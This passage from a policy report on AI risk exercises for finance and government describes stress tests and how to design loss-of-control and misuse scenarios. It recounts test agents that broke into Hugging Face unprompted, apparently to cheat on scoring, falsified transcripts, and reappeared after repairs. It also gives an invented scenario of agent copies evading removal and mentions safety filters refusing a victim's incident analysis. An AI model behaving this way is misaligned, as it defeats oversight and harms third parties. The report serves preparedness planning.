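| Herding by trading agents | Many AI agents sell the same assets at once | Neither, as long as people can stop them | Simulations |
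| AI-enabled cyberattack | People use AI to break into firms' systems | Misuse | Operational test planned for 2027 |
| Failure of a shared supplier | A company that many firms rely on stops working | Neither in itself, but either could cause it | Operational test launched in 2026 |

#### A fall in AI share prices

This is the most conventional of the four, because supervisors have plenty of experience with falling markets. In a small example in November 2026, AI-related shares dropped sharply after the US midterm elections. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. Lenders are increasingly exposed too. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects bond issues by the largest AI data-centre companies to more than double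 in 2026, to over $305 billion.

The Bank of England's current system-wide exercise includes a version of this event. It covers private markets, where funds buy companies or lend to them without going through a stock exchange or a bank. The 46 participants include banks, institutional investors and 17 managers of private funds. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a world in which trade breaks down, UK output falls 4%, the Bank's interest rate reaches 7% and the shares of British technology companies lose half their value.

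In the scenario, AI contributes to the damage in two ways. Investors mark down software companies because they expect AI to take their customers, and higher energy prices and a hardware shortage slow the development of new AI models. The expected gains from AI therefore come late, which is partly why the economy recovers slowly. A fund can use the scenario to learn about its debts, but not about how it would cope with a dangerous AI system.

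The two could occur together. If an AI system caused a serious accident and governments ordered data centres to shut down, AI shares would presumably collapse while firms were still trying to restore their systems. An exercise that tested only the fall in share prices would miss the strain on the people handling both.

#### Herding by trading agents

Suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same bond, and each has an AI agent with orders to sell a tenth of its holding if the risk gets too high. If one agent sells £100 million, the market can absorb it. But if the agents all run on the same underlying model, they may interpret the same news in the same way and try to sell £1 billion within minutes. The price drops, which makes the bond look riskier, so the agents, still following their owners' instructions, sell more.

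Human traders herd as well, but they are slower and somebody usually disagrees. The FPC worries that agents could leave firms and authorities less time to respond. It also sees the problem spreading to ordinary savings. If a million people have agents that watch for better interest rates or bad news about their bank, it could lose deposits much faster than when customers move their money themselves.

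This is still mostly a future risk. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 22% of responding firms used agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% used ones with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank reported in July that trading firms mainly used such systems for research, coding and similar tasks, not for autonomous trading.

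To study herding before it happens, the Bank is working on Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers can use a set-up like this to test how much selling changes when the agents run different models instead of the same one. This is an advantage over the other exercises, where somebody has to guess what an AI system would do. Breeden suggested the work could also explore how agents' goals should take account of the public interest.

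The results will still need careful interpretation, because a trading firm would give its agents its own data, instructions and limits, and might replace the underlying model within months. A simulation can show that herding is possible with the agents tested, but finding none is weak evidence that real agents would not herd.

Herding is not misuse, because nobody intends harm. It is also not loss of control if the funds can switch off their agents without unacceptable damage, even if they lose heavily first. It would be closer to loss of control if agents did so much of the trading that switching them off would close the market.

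#### An AI-enabled cyberattack

Cyberattacks using AI are the clearest case of misuse, and the event regulators are preparing for most actively. In July, the Bank of England set out three possible futures that differ in how fast AI's hacking abilities improve, how soon attackers get hold of them and how quickly firms adapt. In the worst one, known flaws accumulate faster than firms can fix them, and attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms at once.

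Even the best of the three involves disruption. AI also helps defenders find flaws, which somebody then has to fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. A bank that has to install fixes at anything like that pace will sometimes install a bad one and take down its own systems. An exercise that always begins with a criminal would miss this kind of outage.

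The Bank thinks future tests should put more weight on several firms failing together, failures that spread through technology suppliers, and having less time to react.

#### The failure of a shared supplier

CORST26, the operational test that the Bank launched in April 2026, starts from disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. In October, an industry group rehearsed a similar failure. A real one occurred that month, when a power failure in Google Cloud's London region disrupted Revolut, Lloyds Bank, HSBC and others, as described in YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). Microsoft's email and messaging services failed in November. More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a supplier or other third party.

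Testing banks alone can't show how quickly a cloud company would recover. Britain therefore has a regime for "critical third parties", under which financial regulators can demand information from important suppliers and test their resilience. The Treasury Committee had complained that the government was slow to use the regime, and wanted it to cover the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The government designated four cloud providers in July and five more suppliers in November. But the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) thinks the regime will only partly address some of the risks from frontier AI.

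Regulators also don't fully know who depends on whom, much as climate supervisors lacked data on banks' customers. From March 2027, firms will have to report their important suppliers under new rules that the regulators have aligned. These reports should help regulators choose scenarios that affect many firms at once.

### Where loss of control is missing

None of these four events is a loss of control. Loss of control could cause a supplier to fail, but a cloud outage in an exercise normally ends when engineers repair the fault, with no AI system working against them.

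The FPC does take the possibility seriously. Its November record refers to recent incidents in which agents, alone or in groups, were hard to keep to the goals their developers and users intended. The FPC calls for strict limits on what agents can access, close monitoring, and rigorous testing of AI models by specialists such as the AI Security Institute. In the July report, the Bank cited an assessment by METR, an independent research organisation, that AI developers' internal agents plausibly had the means to start running without permission, though not robustly.

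These measures are sensible, but they are mostly meant to prevent the failure. Testing a model in a laboratory can show whether it disobeys instructions. It takes an exercise to find out whether a bank would notice an agent doing so in its own systems at night, and whether the person on duty could shut it off. The December exercise or the 2027 test might include such a case, since both involve frontier AI, but Business Quarter's account describes only "concurrent incidents" and cyber disruption.

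### Testing at the speed of AI

CORST26 began in April 2026, and the Bank of England will publish its findings in summer 2027, roughly 15 months later. The Bank's private-markets exercise should take about as long. It launched in December 2025, the Bank released the scenario in June 2026, and it expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027. In the previous system-wide exercise, five months passed between the launch and the first round of the scenario, according to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario*.

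AI can change a great deal in 15 months. METR has estimated that the length of the software tasks AI models complete half the time, measured in a human expert's hours, doubles about every four months, where its earlier estimate was seven. The growth over the course of the test would then be:

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

A doubling time of four months implies growth of about 13 times (2^3.75) over this period, and one of seven months implies a little over four times. The Bank of England put the latest models at 16 hours in July, so they would reach between 70 and 215 hours, or roughly two to five working weeks. This is only an extrapolation, and it is based on software tasks rather than cyberattacks. But by the time firms read the findings, attackers could be much more capable than they were when the firms answered the questions.

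Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the gap more serious. The Bank cites evidence that they may be only four to eight months behind the best closed models, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. An ability that only a few trusted companies have when a test begins could be available to criminals before the results come out. In December 2026, eight months into CORST26, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

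This matters less for a test that starts from the failure, because it relies on few assumptions about the attacker. If CORST26 finds that banks can't restore their records without a particular cloud provider, that will probably still be true in summer 2027, whatever has happened to AI. Assumptions about the attack, such as how many firms it hits at once or how soon somebody exploits a flaw after firms learn of it, go out of date much sooner. The frontier AI scenario planned for 2027 will probably depend more on such assumptions. If that test also takes 15 months, its findings will not appear until 2028.

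The exercises are slow partly because firms have to collect data, model the effects and attend workshops, and the Bank has to compare their answers. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test* reports that when a House of Lords committee urged the Bank to finish the private-markets exercise urgently, Bailey declined, saying that he wanted to be "mindful of the constraints of participating firms". The Bank cannot compel private credit firms to take part, so it has to be reasonable about deadlines. Operational tests also need technology staff, who would otherwise be fixing the flaws that AI has found.

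### What a quick exercise gives up

The FCA and the Ministry of Defence tried a lighter format, putting about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence through a scenario with false satellite navigation signals, several damaged undersea cables and a cyberattack on a station where a cable comes ashore. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said many of the plans that firms had made on their own failed once the simulated attack began, YAC News reports. Firms knew their own weaknesses but were less sure of the ones they shared with competitors. The FCA afterwards told them to check whether a backup supplier would still cope if everyone else switched to it at once.

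Firms in the exercise also wanted more certainty about the threats before they spent more on defences, which Rathi called an instinct to delay. Even without that certainty, firms can at least find out whether two backup cables follow the same route.

An exercise like this provides weak evidence. The participants met under a rule against attributing remarks, so outsiders have only the organisers' account of what went wrong. More importantly, participants say what they would do, and nobody checks that they could do it. A bank's plan that fails under questioning from competitors is probably a bad one, but we learn very little if the bank says it would restore its payment records in six hours and nobody objects. Quick exercises are therefore much better at finding problems than at giving reassurance.

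Slower tests are also needed to find out how big a problem is. Suppose three payment firms each send six million payments a day and would all use the same backup network, which can carry ten million. An afternoon's discussion could reveal that they had chosen the same backup, but they would need their data to work out that eight million payments a day would not get through and which customers would be affected.

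A reasonable compromise is to keep the long test for recovery, where findings stay relevant for longer, and run short exercises every few months on whatever has changed in AI. The Bank is already moving in this direction with the authorities' exercise in December and a forum, set up in July, where important firms with access to frontier models share what they learn. It could also release CORST findings in stages, since it has already promised interim findings from the private-markets exercise after the first round. Firms in an operational test have at least as much reason to want early findings.

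Soon after a short exercise, regulators could check some of the claims firms made in it. The FPC says firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, using backups that nobody can alter. A bank that has promised to restore its payment records in six hours could try this on spare machines over a weekend, and the regulator could ask to see how long it took.

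## Building a loss-of-control scenario

Regulators know how to write a scenario about a failed cloud provider. It is harder to write one in which an AI system caused the failure and engineers can't simply switch the system off. The designer has to decide what the system can do, how it reacts when people try to stop it, and how much of this anyone can see. It helps to build the scenario around one difficult decision and to record which parts are guesswork.

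### The decision under test

A designer should start by choosing an institution and a function it has to perform. For example, an exercise could test whether a health ministry and a central bank can agree, within a few hours, to shut down part of a cloud provider that hospitals and banks use. This is easier to test than "the government's readiness for rogue AI", which is too vague, because the designer can find out who would make the decision and observers can tell whether they made it in time.

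This choice also determines how much detail the scenario needs. A scenario that tests an AI developer's night shift can end when somebody stops the system, so it doesn't need to cover the effects on hospitals. A scenario that tests ministers has to describe who would suffer from a shutdown, but it can leave out nearly everything about how the AI model works.

A good way to choose a function to test is to look at known gaps in emergency planning. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that AI developers set rules for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that California, New York and the EU now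 require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. A US exercise could start when a federal agency receives an incident report, and test who takes charge.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The starting event will be more convincing if something like it has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Both companies and outside investigators have published accounts of the incident.

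OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, though no human told them to. An internal research model did most of the damage. Many of the agents had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

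The timing is particularly useful to a scenario designer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff repaired it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it happened.

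Meanwhile, on 16 July, Hugging Face had announced the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was responsible and had reported the matter to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack. Nobody had ordered it, and Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

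The direct harm was limited. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or data. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its services. Its response still disrupted its own work. OpenAI restricted access to the model, delayed training its most advanced systems, and in late August still had its largest planned run of one type of training on hold.

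OpenAI could still stop the agents by ending the test, so this was not loss of control in the strict sense. The company called it a "warning shot". The conditions were also unusual, and OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can be more than a hundred times weaker in the set-up that ChatGPT customers use. A designer who relies on this precedent should therefore start the scenario inside a developer's own systems rather than with a member of the public asking a chatbot for help.

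A loss-of-control scenario could also credibly start in a government laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model an unsolvable hacking task. AISI reports that the model tried to get into the institute's own testing systems, and that the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Scenarios that developers write themselves

AI developers should already have some scenarios that a regulator could use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, asks developers of the most advanced models to write scenarios for every large-scale risk they identify. They always have to consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents. They then have to model how the harm could happen and estimate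 how likely and how severe it would be. A verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough, so developers don't have to invent a precise percentage.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is wider than the definition emergency planners tend to use, since it doesn't require control to be hard to regain. In July, OpenAI could shut down its agents but was clearly not directing them reliably. A designer who borrows a developer's scenario should check which definition the developer used, because under the wider one the exercise may end as soon as somebody shuts the model down.

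The code also lists features that make a risk worse. The harm may unfold faster than people can respond, trigger other harms, or be hard or impossible to reverse, and a few actors or events may be enough to cause it. These features make a good checklist for a draft scenario. If the harm in the draft is slow, isolated and easy to undo, the draft probably describes a malfunction rather than a loss of control.

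Developers' scenarios have some of the same strengths and weaknesses as those that banks wrote for the European Central Bank. A developer knows its own systems best, but it may prefer scenarios that its safeguards can handle. The code lets the developer choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are appropriate. The public sees at most a summary of the results. A regulator would therefore need to compare scenarios from several developers.

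There may also be a gap in coverage. Developers carry out the full risk assessment at least once before they put a model on the market, and lighter checks throughout its life. But OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July. A regulator that collected scenarios only for commercial products could miss the systems with the fewest safeguards.

### Access, scale and resistance

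The scenario has to state which systems the AI can reach, what it has permission to do there, and how many copies of it are running. An agent that can read a hospital's appointment list threatens patients' privacy, but one that can change prescription doses could kill them.

The designer should state these things as facts without explaining how the AI got its access. Ministers don't need the explanation to decide whether to shut down a data centre. Leaving it out also makes a leaked script of little use to an attacker and keeps the exercise from turning into an argument about whether a particular security flaw exists.

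A scenario's scale determines whether people can follow what is going on. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 190 hours. In a scenario with three agents, an engineer can read everything they write, but with 1,200 she has to rely on software to pick out what matters.

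A large group of agents may be poorly organised. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes got in one another's way, and some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. A scenario in which every agent works flawlessly towards one goal would go well beyond this evidence.

The designer also has to decide how the AI system reacts when people try to stop it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to supervise them, and the trouble ends once somebody disconnects them from each other. He compares this remedy to the automatic trading halts used when a stock market falls too quickly. In an adversarial case, the AI works against the response, so the authorities need a series of increasingly drastic measures and the legal power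 to use them. An exercise on accidental loss of control mainly tests whether such automatic halts exist and work. An adversarial exercise tests human judgement better but relies on more guesses about the AI.

### What the authorities can see

It helps to write two timelines, one for what is happening and one for what each participant knows, because they can differ enormously. In July, 72 hours after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, nobody had connected them to OpenAI. A scenario in which officials know from the start which company's AI is responsible would skip what may be the hardest part.

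Monitoring can shorten the delay, so the designer should specify what monitoring is in place. OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Future systems may give less warning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight could weaken. According to the House of Lords Library, AISI noted in December 2025 that some of the abilities an AI model would need to evade human control were improving.

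The tools for investigating an incident may fail as well. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. A scenario could include a similar refusal at an inconvenient point to test whether participants have an alternative ready.

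Even a good investigation takes longer than the crisis. METR assembled an outside team of three people, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered often unreliable, and their data did not cover all of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Officials in a three-day exercise should therefore get partial information, some of it wrong, and never a complete explanation.

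### A response that does harm

If the authorities can stop the AI without causing harm, they have nothing to decide. Gruetzemacher argues that containing an AI system means cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. People need these too, so containment can itself cause a disaster. A good scenario makes the participants choose between that harm and the harm from the AI.

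OpenAI's new rules show how much the choice depends on who bears the consequences. For the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is sensible for a research test, where a needless pause wastes some computing time. A cloud provider that applied it to machines running hospital records might do more harm through false alarms than it prevented.

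The script should therefore describe the harm from a shutdown in terms that participants can't dismiss, such as how many hospitals would lose access to their records, for how long, and which banks' customers would be unable to pay for food. Participants from those organisations can correct the figures and suggest ways to make a shutdown less harmful, such as giving hospitals six hours' notice to print patients' drug charts.

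### Severity levels and the end point

Severity levels limit how far the scenario can escalate. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes. In an adversarial incident, Class 0 calls for closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. Class 1 involves shutting down networks or computing capacity, with countries coordinating their response. In Class 2, governments shut down critical infrastructure such as power and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

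The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a five-level scale of warning signs, beginning with normal operation and no sign of trouble. This kind of scale helps an official decide when to alert the minister, while a severity scale helps the minister decide how much disruption to accept. The designer should set in advance what would move the scenario up a level, such as the AI reaching a second cloud provider, so that the organisers don't make things worse just because the participants are coping well.

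Class 1 seems the most useful for most exercises with ministers. Class 0 is mainly a matter for engineers. Class 2 would test whether a government could keep functioning after turning off its own electricity. That is worth testing but needs its own exercise.

The scenario's end point needs care because restoring services doesn't mean the danger is over. Gruetzemacher warns that if the authorities lift the restrictions before removing the threat, they will be back where they started. Something similar happened on a small scale inside OpenAI, where the agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day its timeline lists the damaged service as rebuilt. The scenario can therefore end once the participants have decided what evidence they would need before restarting, even if they haven't defeated the AI.

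### An invented example over 72 hours

No authority has run the following illustrative scenario. It tests whether ministers, health officials and a central bank can decide to shut down a cloud provider. The provider has four data centres, each serving ten hospitals, and three large banks use all four to process card payments. The incident is adversarial and falls in Class 1.

| Hour | What is happening | What the authorities know | What they have to decide |
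|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents from an AI developer's internal test are running in one data centre without permission | The provider reports strange activity in 60 customers' accounts and suspects criminals | Who takes charge, and whom to warn |
| 6 | The developer has ended its test, but copies of the agents keep running at the provider | The developer thinks its agents are responsible but can't say how many copies exist | Whether to shut one data centre, which would cut off ten hospitals |
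| 24 | Copies are running in all four data centres and reappear when engineers remove them | Nobody has found altered medical records, but the logs may be unreliable | Whether to shut all four, which would cut off 40 hospitals and stop card payments at three banks |
| 72 | The data centres have been dark for two days, and inactive copies may remain in backups | The provider says its systems are clean, and the developer is less sure | Whether to restart, and on whose word |

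The last row assumes that the participants order the shutdown at hour 24. If each hospital cancels 50 planned operations a day, the hospitals will have cancelled 4,000 operations over the two days, and the pressure to restart will be intense. If the participants refuse to shut the data centres, the organisers need a different final step. Copies could turn up at a second provider abroad, so that ministers have to ask a foreign government to shut data centres after refusing to do so themselves.

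The decision at hour 6 is a choice between acting cheaply on poor evidence and acting expensively on better evidence. An early shutdown cuts off ten hospitals for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the developer is wrong about the copies, but cuts off 40 hospitals later if it is right. If p is the probability that the threat is real, and the shutdown would last equally long in either case:

hospitals cut off by acting at hour 6 = 10

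hospitals cut off on average by waiting = 40p

Acting early is better if p is more than 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. This assumes that the early shutdown would work. If it had only a 50% chance of working, on average half of the real threats would spread anyway and cut off the other 30 hospitals. Acting early would then cut off an average of 10 + 15p hospitals, and the threshold would rise to 40%. But the threshold would fall if the agents were likely to do serious harm while everyone waited.

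The participants have to judge p themselves, so the designer doesn't need to supply a value. The sum shows them what to ask the developer and the provider in the few minutes they may have: how sure are you, and would shutting one building be enough?

### Labelling each link

The designer should label each link in the scenario as something that has happened, something researchers have shown in tests, or an assumption.

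| Link in the scenario | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test enter another company's systems | Has happened | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| The victim can't tell whose agents they are | Has happened | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| The developer identifies its agents within six hours | Assumed | OpenAI took nine days |
| An AI system resists being shut down | Shown in tests | Research that Gruetzemacher cites |
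| Copies keep running after the developer ends the test | Assumed | In July, activity fell as the agents' runs ended |
| Agents return after engineers repair the system | Has happened | Inside OpenAI, July 2026 |
| A data-centre failure disrupts several banks | Has happened | Google Cloud in London, October 2026 |
| Only shutting whole data centres stops the copies | Assumed | No precedent |

Half of these links have happened, but never together, so the precedents don't show how likely the whole scenario is. The decision at hour 24 depends on the two least-supported assumptions in the table: that copies survive outside the developer's control, and that only a shutdown stops them. The labels also may not show differences in scale. The agents that returned after OpenAI's repairs were still running on OpenAI's own machines, which is a much smaller problem than copies in a company that serves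 40 hospitals.

Labels become outdated, so each one needs a date. Before July 2026, for example, a careful designer might have labelled the first link "shown in tests".

The labels are most useful for finding out which assumptions the exercise depends on. Suppose the designer changes one, so that the copies stop running when the developer ends its test. By hour 6 the agents have gone, and there is no reason to shut any data centre. The authorities instead have to decide whether to believe the developer that the danger is over. That would be a hard decision, and one for technical staff and regulators more than for ministers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Officials might reasonably want someone other than the developer to check.

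If the developer instead took nine days to identify its agents, as in July, ministers at hour 24 would be considering a shutdown because of what looked like an ordinary crime. The police would probably be leading the response, and the only engineers who understood the agents would not be in the room. The exercise would then test whether anyone thought to ask AI developers if they were missing something.

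An organiser with time for only one version should choose the one that tests the decision selected at the start. With more time, the organiser can usefully run both versions of the most doubtful link. If participants make the same preparations in both, nobody needs to settle whether the assumption is realistic.

### Whether the scenario is too speculative

A sceptic could accept all these labels and still think the exercise a waste of ministers' time. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively evade human control will become a significant risk. Officials also have plenty of other emergencies to rehearse that have happened before.

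Governments have begun to prepare for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have taken part in exercises on AI emergencies, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). These preparations show that governments take the subject seriously, but not that the danger is likely, since governments also prepare for emergencies that never happen.

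The July incident is a better answer to the sceptic, at least for the beginning of the scenario. AI agents have now attacked another company without anyone asking them to, and their developer took more than a week to notice. The sceptic's objection still applies to the later stages. Nobody has had to shut down a cloud provider to stop an AI system, and going from a hacked research platform to 40 hospitals is a large step.

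The exercise can still be worthwhile if its main findings don't depend on those links. Suppose it reveals that the hospitals can work for only eight hours without the cloud provider, or that no minister has the legal power to order a shutdown. The first problem would matter just as much after a fire, and the second after an ordinary cyberattack. A finding that matters only if copies of an AI can survive for days outside the developer's control is less well supported.

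Designers can also rely too much on the precedent. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. If every link in a scenario had to have happened already, the exercise would only repeat the July 2026 incident, with the same mild consequences.

### When nothing is left to decide

Some experts worry about loss of control mainly because they think it could end in human extinction. An exercise that included extinction would seem pointless, because the participants would have nothing left to decide. Gruetzemacher largely agrees. He divides loss of control into cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible, and thinks that only the costly ones need a response plan.

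Climate exercises faced a similar difficulty with irreversible warming. An ice sheet's collapse can become unavoidable long before most of the flooding arrives. The exercises mostly left such changes out, as the NGFS did with tipping points. This kept them manageable, since a bank can decide what to do about mortgages on flooded homes but not about the collapse of society. It also created the false comfort that the actuaries complained about.

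Leaving out the worst outcome would distort an AI exercise even more than a climate stress test. A bank has reasons to avoid bad mortgages whether or not an ice sheet collapses, but a minister has little reason to cut off 40 hospitals if the worst the AI can do is disrupt 60 customers' accounts. Participants who don't know about the larger danger will refuse to act, and the organisers may wrongly conclude that they were timid.

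Presenting extinction as the certain result of failure would distort the exercise in the other direction. Suppose that shutting down the data centres would do £2 billion of damage and would prevent a loss of £20 billion if the threat is real. The shutdown is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real is more than 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. If the loss is £2 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.1%. If the participants treat the loss as unlimited, any probability above zero justifies any shutdown, including one that turns off hospitals.

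A better approach is to tell the participants that the worst outcome is possible, give them advisers who disagree about how likely it is, and end the exercise before it could happen. The participants then have to act under the same uncertainty a real government would face. Afterwards, the organisers should say that the exercise stopped short of the worst case, so that nobody takes a good result as proof that the country could survive that outcome.

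A scenario can include a permanent loss short of extinction. For example, a government might have to abandon a computer network it could never trust again and rebuild its services elsewhere, just as a town might have to move away from a rising sea. Participants would have a lot to decide, starting with which services to rebuild first.

A reverse stress test can also start from the extinction-level version. Participants look for the last moment when somebody could have prevented it and ask what that person lacked. Gruetzemacher wants such cases studied so that work done in advance can make them recoverable. His suggestions include physical switches for shutting down energy infrastructure quickly. He also recommends making supplies of food, medicine and power more resilient, so that a shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be more willing to order one.

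## Building a misuse scenario

In a misuse scenario, people direct the AI, so the designer has to decide who the attackers are, what they want, how much AI helps them and what they do when the defenders respond. The damage, such as locked records or sick patients, may look much the same as in a loss-of-control scenario, but a human attacker can pick the weakest target, wait for a busy day, demand money or give up. Climate scenarios offer little guidance on designing an attacker because they don't have one.

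### What the attacker wants

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, published three AI attack scenarios in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Each scenario specifies the attackers, their motive and their targets.

| Attackers | Goal | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised criminals, some with links to states | Money | Smaller banks, other financial firms, crypto companies | One bank fails, some crypto companies go bankrupt, and customers move their deposits to larger banks |
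| Intelligence services of highly capable states | Secrets | Large banks, central banks and other authorities | Services keep running, but foreign competitors profit from stolen information |
| Less capable states and their allies | Disruption and public distrust | Payment and clearing systems, the most important banks | Severe disruption across the system, alongside a disinformation campaign |

The attacker's goal determines which responses could work. Criminals may leave if the theft becomes too expensive. Spies want to go unnoticed, and in the ESRB's version the central banks see more attacks but remain convinced that nobody has got in. An exercise based on that scenario would need somebody to discover the spies, or the participants would have nothing to decide. Saboteurs gain from panic, so what the authorities tell the public may matter as much as how fast engineers repair the systems.

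There is good reason to include a state attacker in an exercise on vital services. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed states were linked to about three-quarters of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The share is probably lower for ordinary companies, which criminals attack for money.

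The ESRB attaches no likelihoods to its scenarios and calls them illustrative. They are storylines, so a designer would still have to specify how many banks lose which services, and for how long. In all three, EU institutions lack AI as good as the attackers', which makes the outcomes worse. Rerunning each scenario without that assumption would be worthwhile.

The two British scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies date from October 2025 and come from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), an industry group the Bank of England co-chairs. Breeden describes them as severe but plausible and says they are meant to support firms' own testing. They predate the AI models that alarmed regulators in spring 2026, so a firm using them should check whether to make the attackers faster or more skilled.

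### How much AI adds

Researchers call the difference that AI makes to an attacker's abilities "uplift". It can take two forms, because AI can increase the number of people who try an attack as well as the chance that each attempt works:

successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds

Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year and 2% succeed, resulting in two victims. If AI triples the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, there are nine victims. A researcher who measured only the success rate would report a 50% increase, even though the number of victims rose by 350%.

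Attempts increase mainly because they become cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small bank has a 10% chance of earning a gang £1 million. The attack is worth £100,000 on average, so the gang won't bother if it costs £300,000 in skilled labour. If AI cuts the cost to £50,000, the small bank becomes a target. The ESRB expects this kind of change to enlarge the pool of attackers that a financial firm has to take seriously.

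The designer also has to decide which AI models the attackers can get. *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a November 2026 ECB analysis that compared American and Chinese models. Chinese models matched Anthropic's Mythos on simpler hacking tasks four months after its release to a restricted group in April, and many Chinese models are cheap and open-weight. But only the most advanced models could do the harder tasks.

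A reasonable scenario could therefore give criminals the simpler abilities of a leading model from a few months earlier, and reserve the hardest attacks for states. The designer can relax this limit by including a leak, as in the ESRB's disruption scenario, where the attacking state passes its model to criminals and activists, who then join the attack.

### Defenders who also use AI

A scenario that gives AI only to attackers will usually exaggerate the damage, because banks can use the same models to find flaws in their own software and spot intruders. The ESRB thinks AI will probably help defenders more in the long run but gives attackers a decisive advantage for now. BIS's *A Mythos moment?* (2026) also warns that the costs may favour attackers.

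Attackers can act quickly without anyone's permission, while a bank has to test a software fix before installing it, may have to wait for a supplier to write it, and often relies on old systems that are hard to protect. Releasing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. The ESRB reports that AI can shorten the time before widespread attacks from weeks to hours. CMORG has told financial firms they may need to fix flaws within days instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

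Installing software updates quickly can also cause damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion. A scenario could make participants choose between installing an untested fix immediately and leaving a known flaw open while they test the fix.

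Participants could also have to choose whether to automate their response to alerts. A bank with more alerts than its staff can investigate can let software disconnect suspicious systems immediately, which may stop a working service, or wait for a person to look, which gives real intruders more time inside. The designer should ask each firm in advance which option it has chosen, because the answer determines how the attack unfolds.

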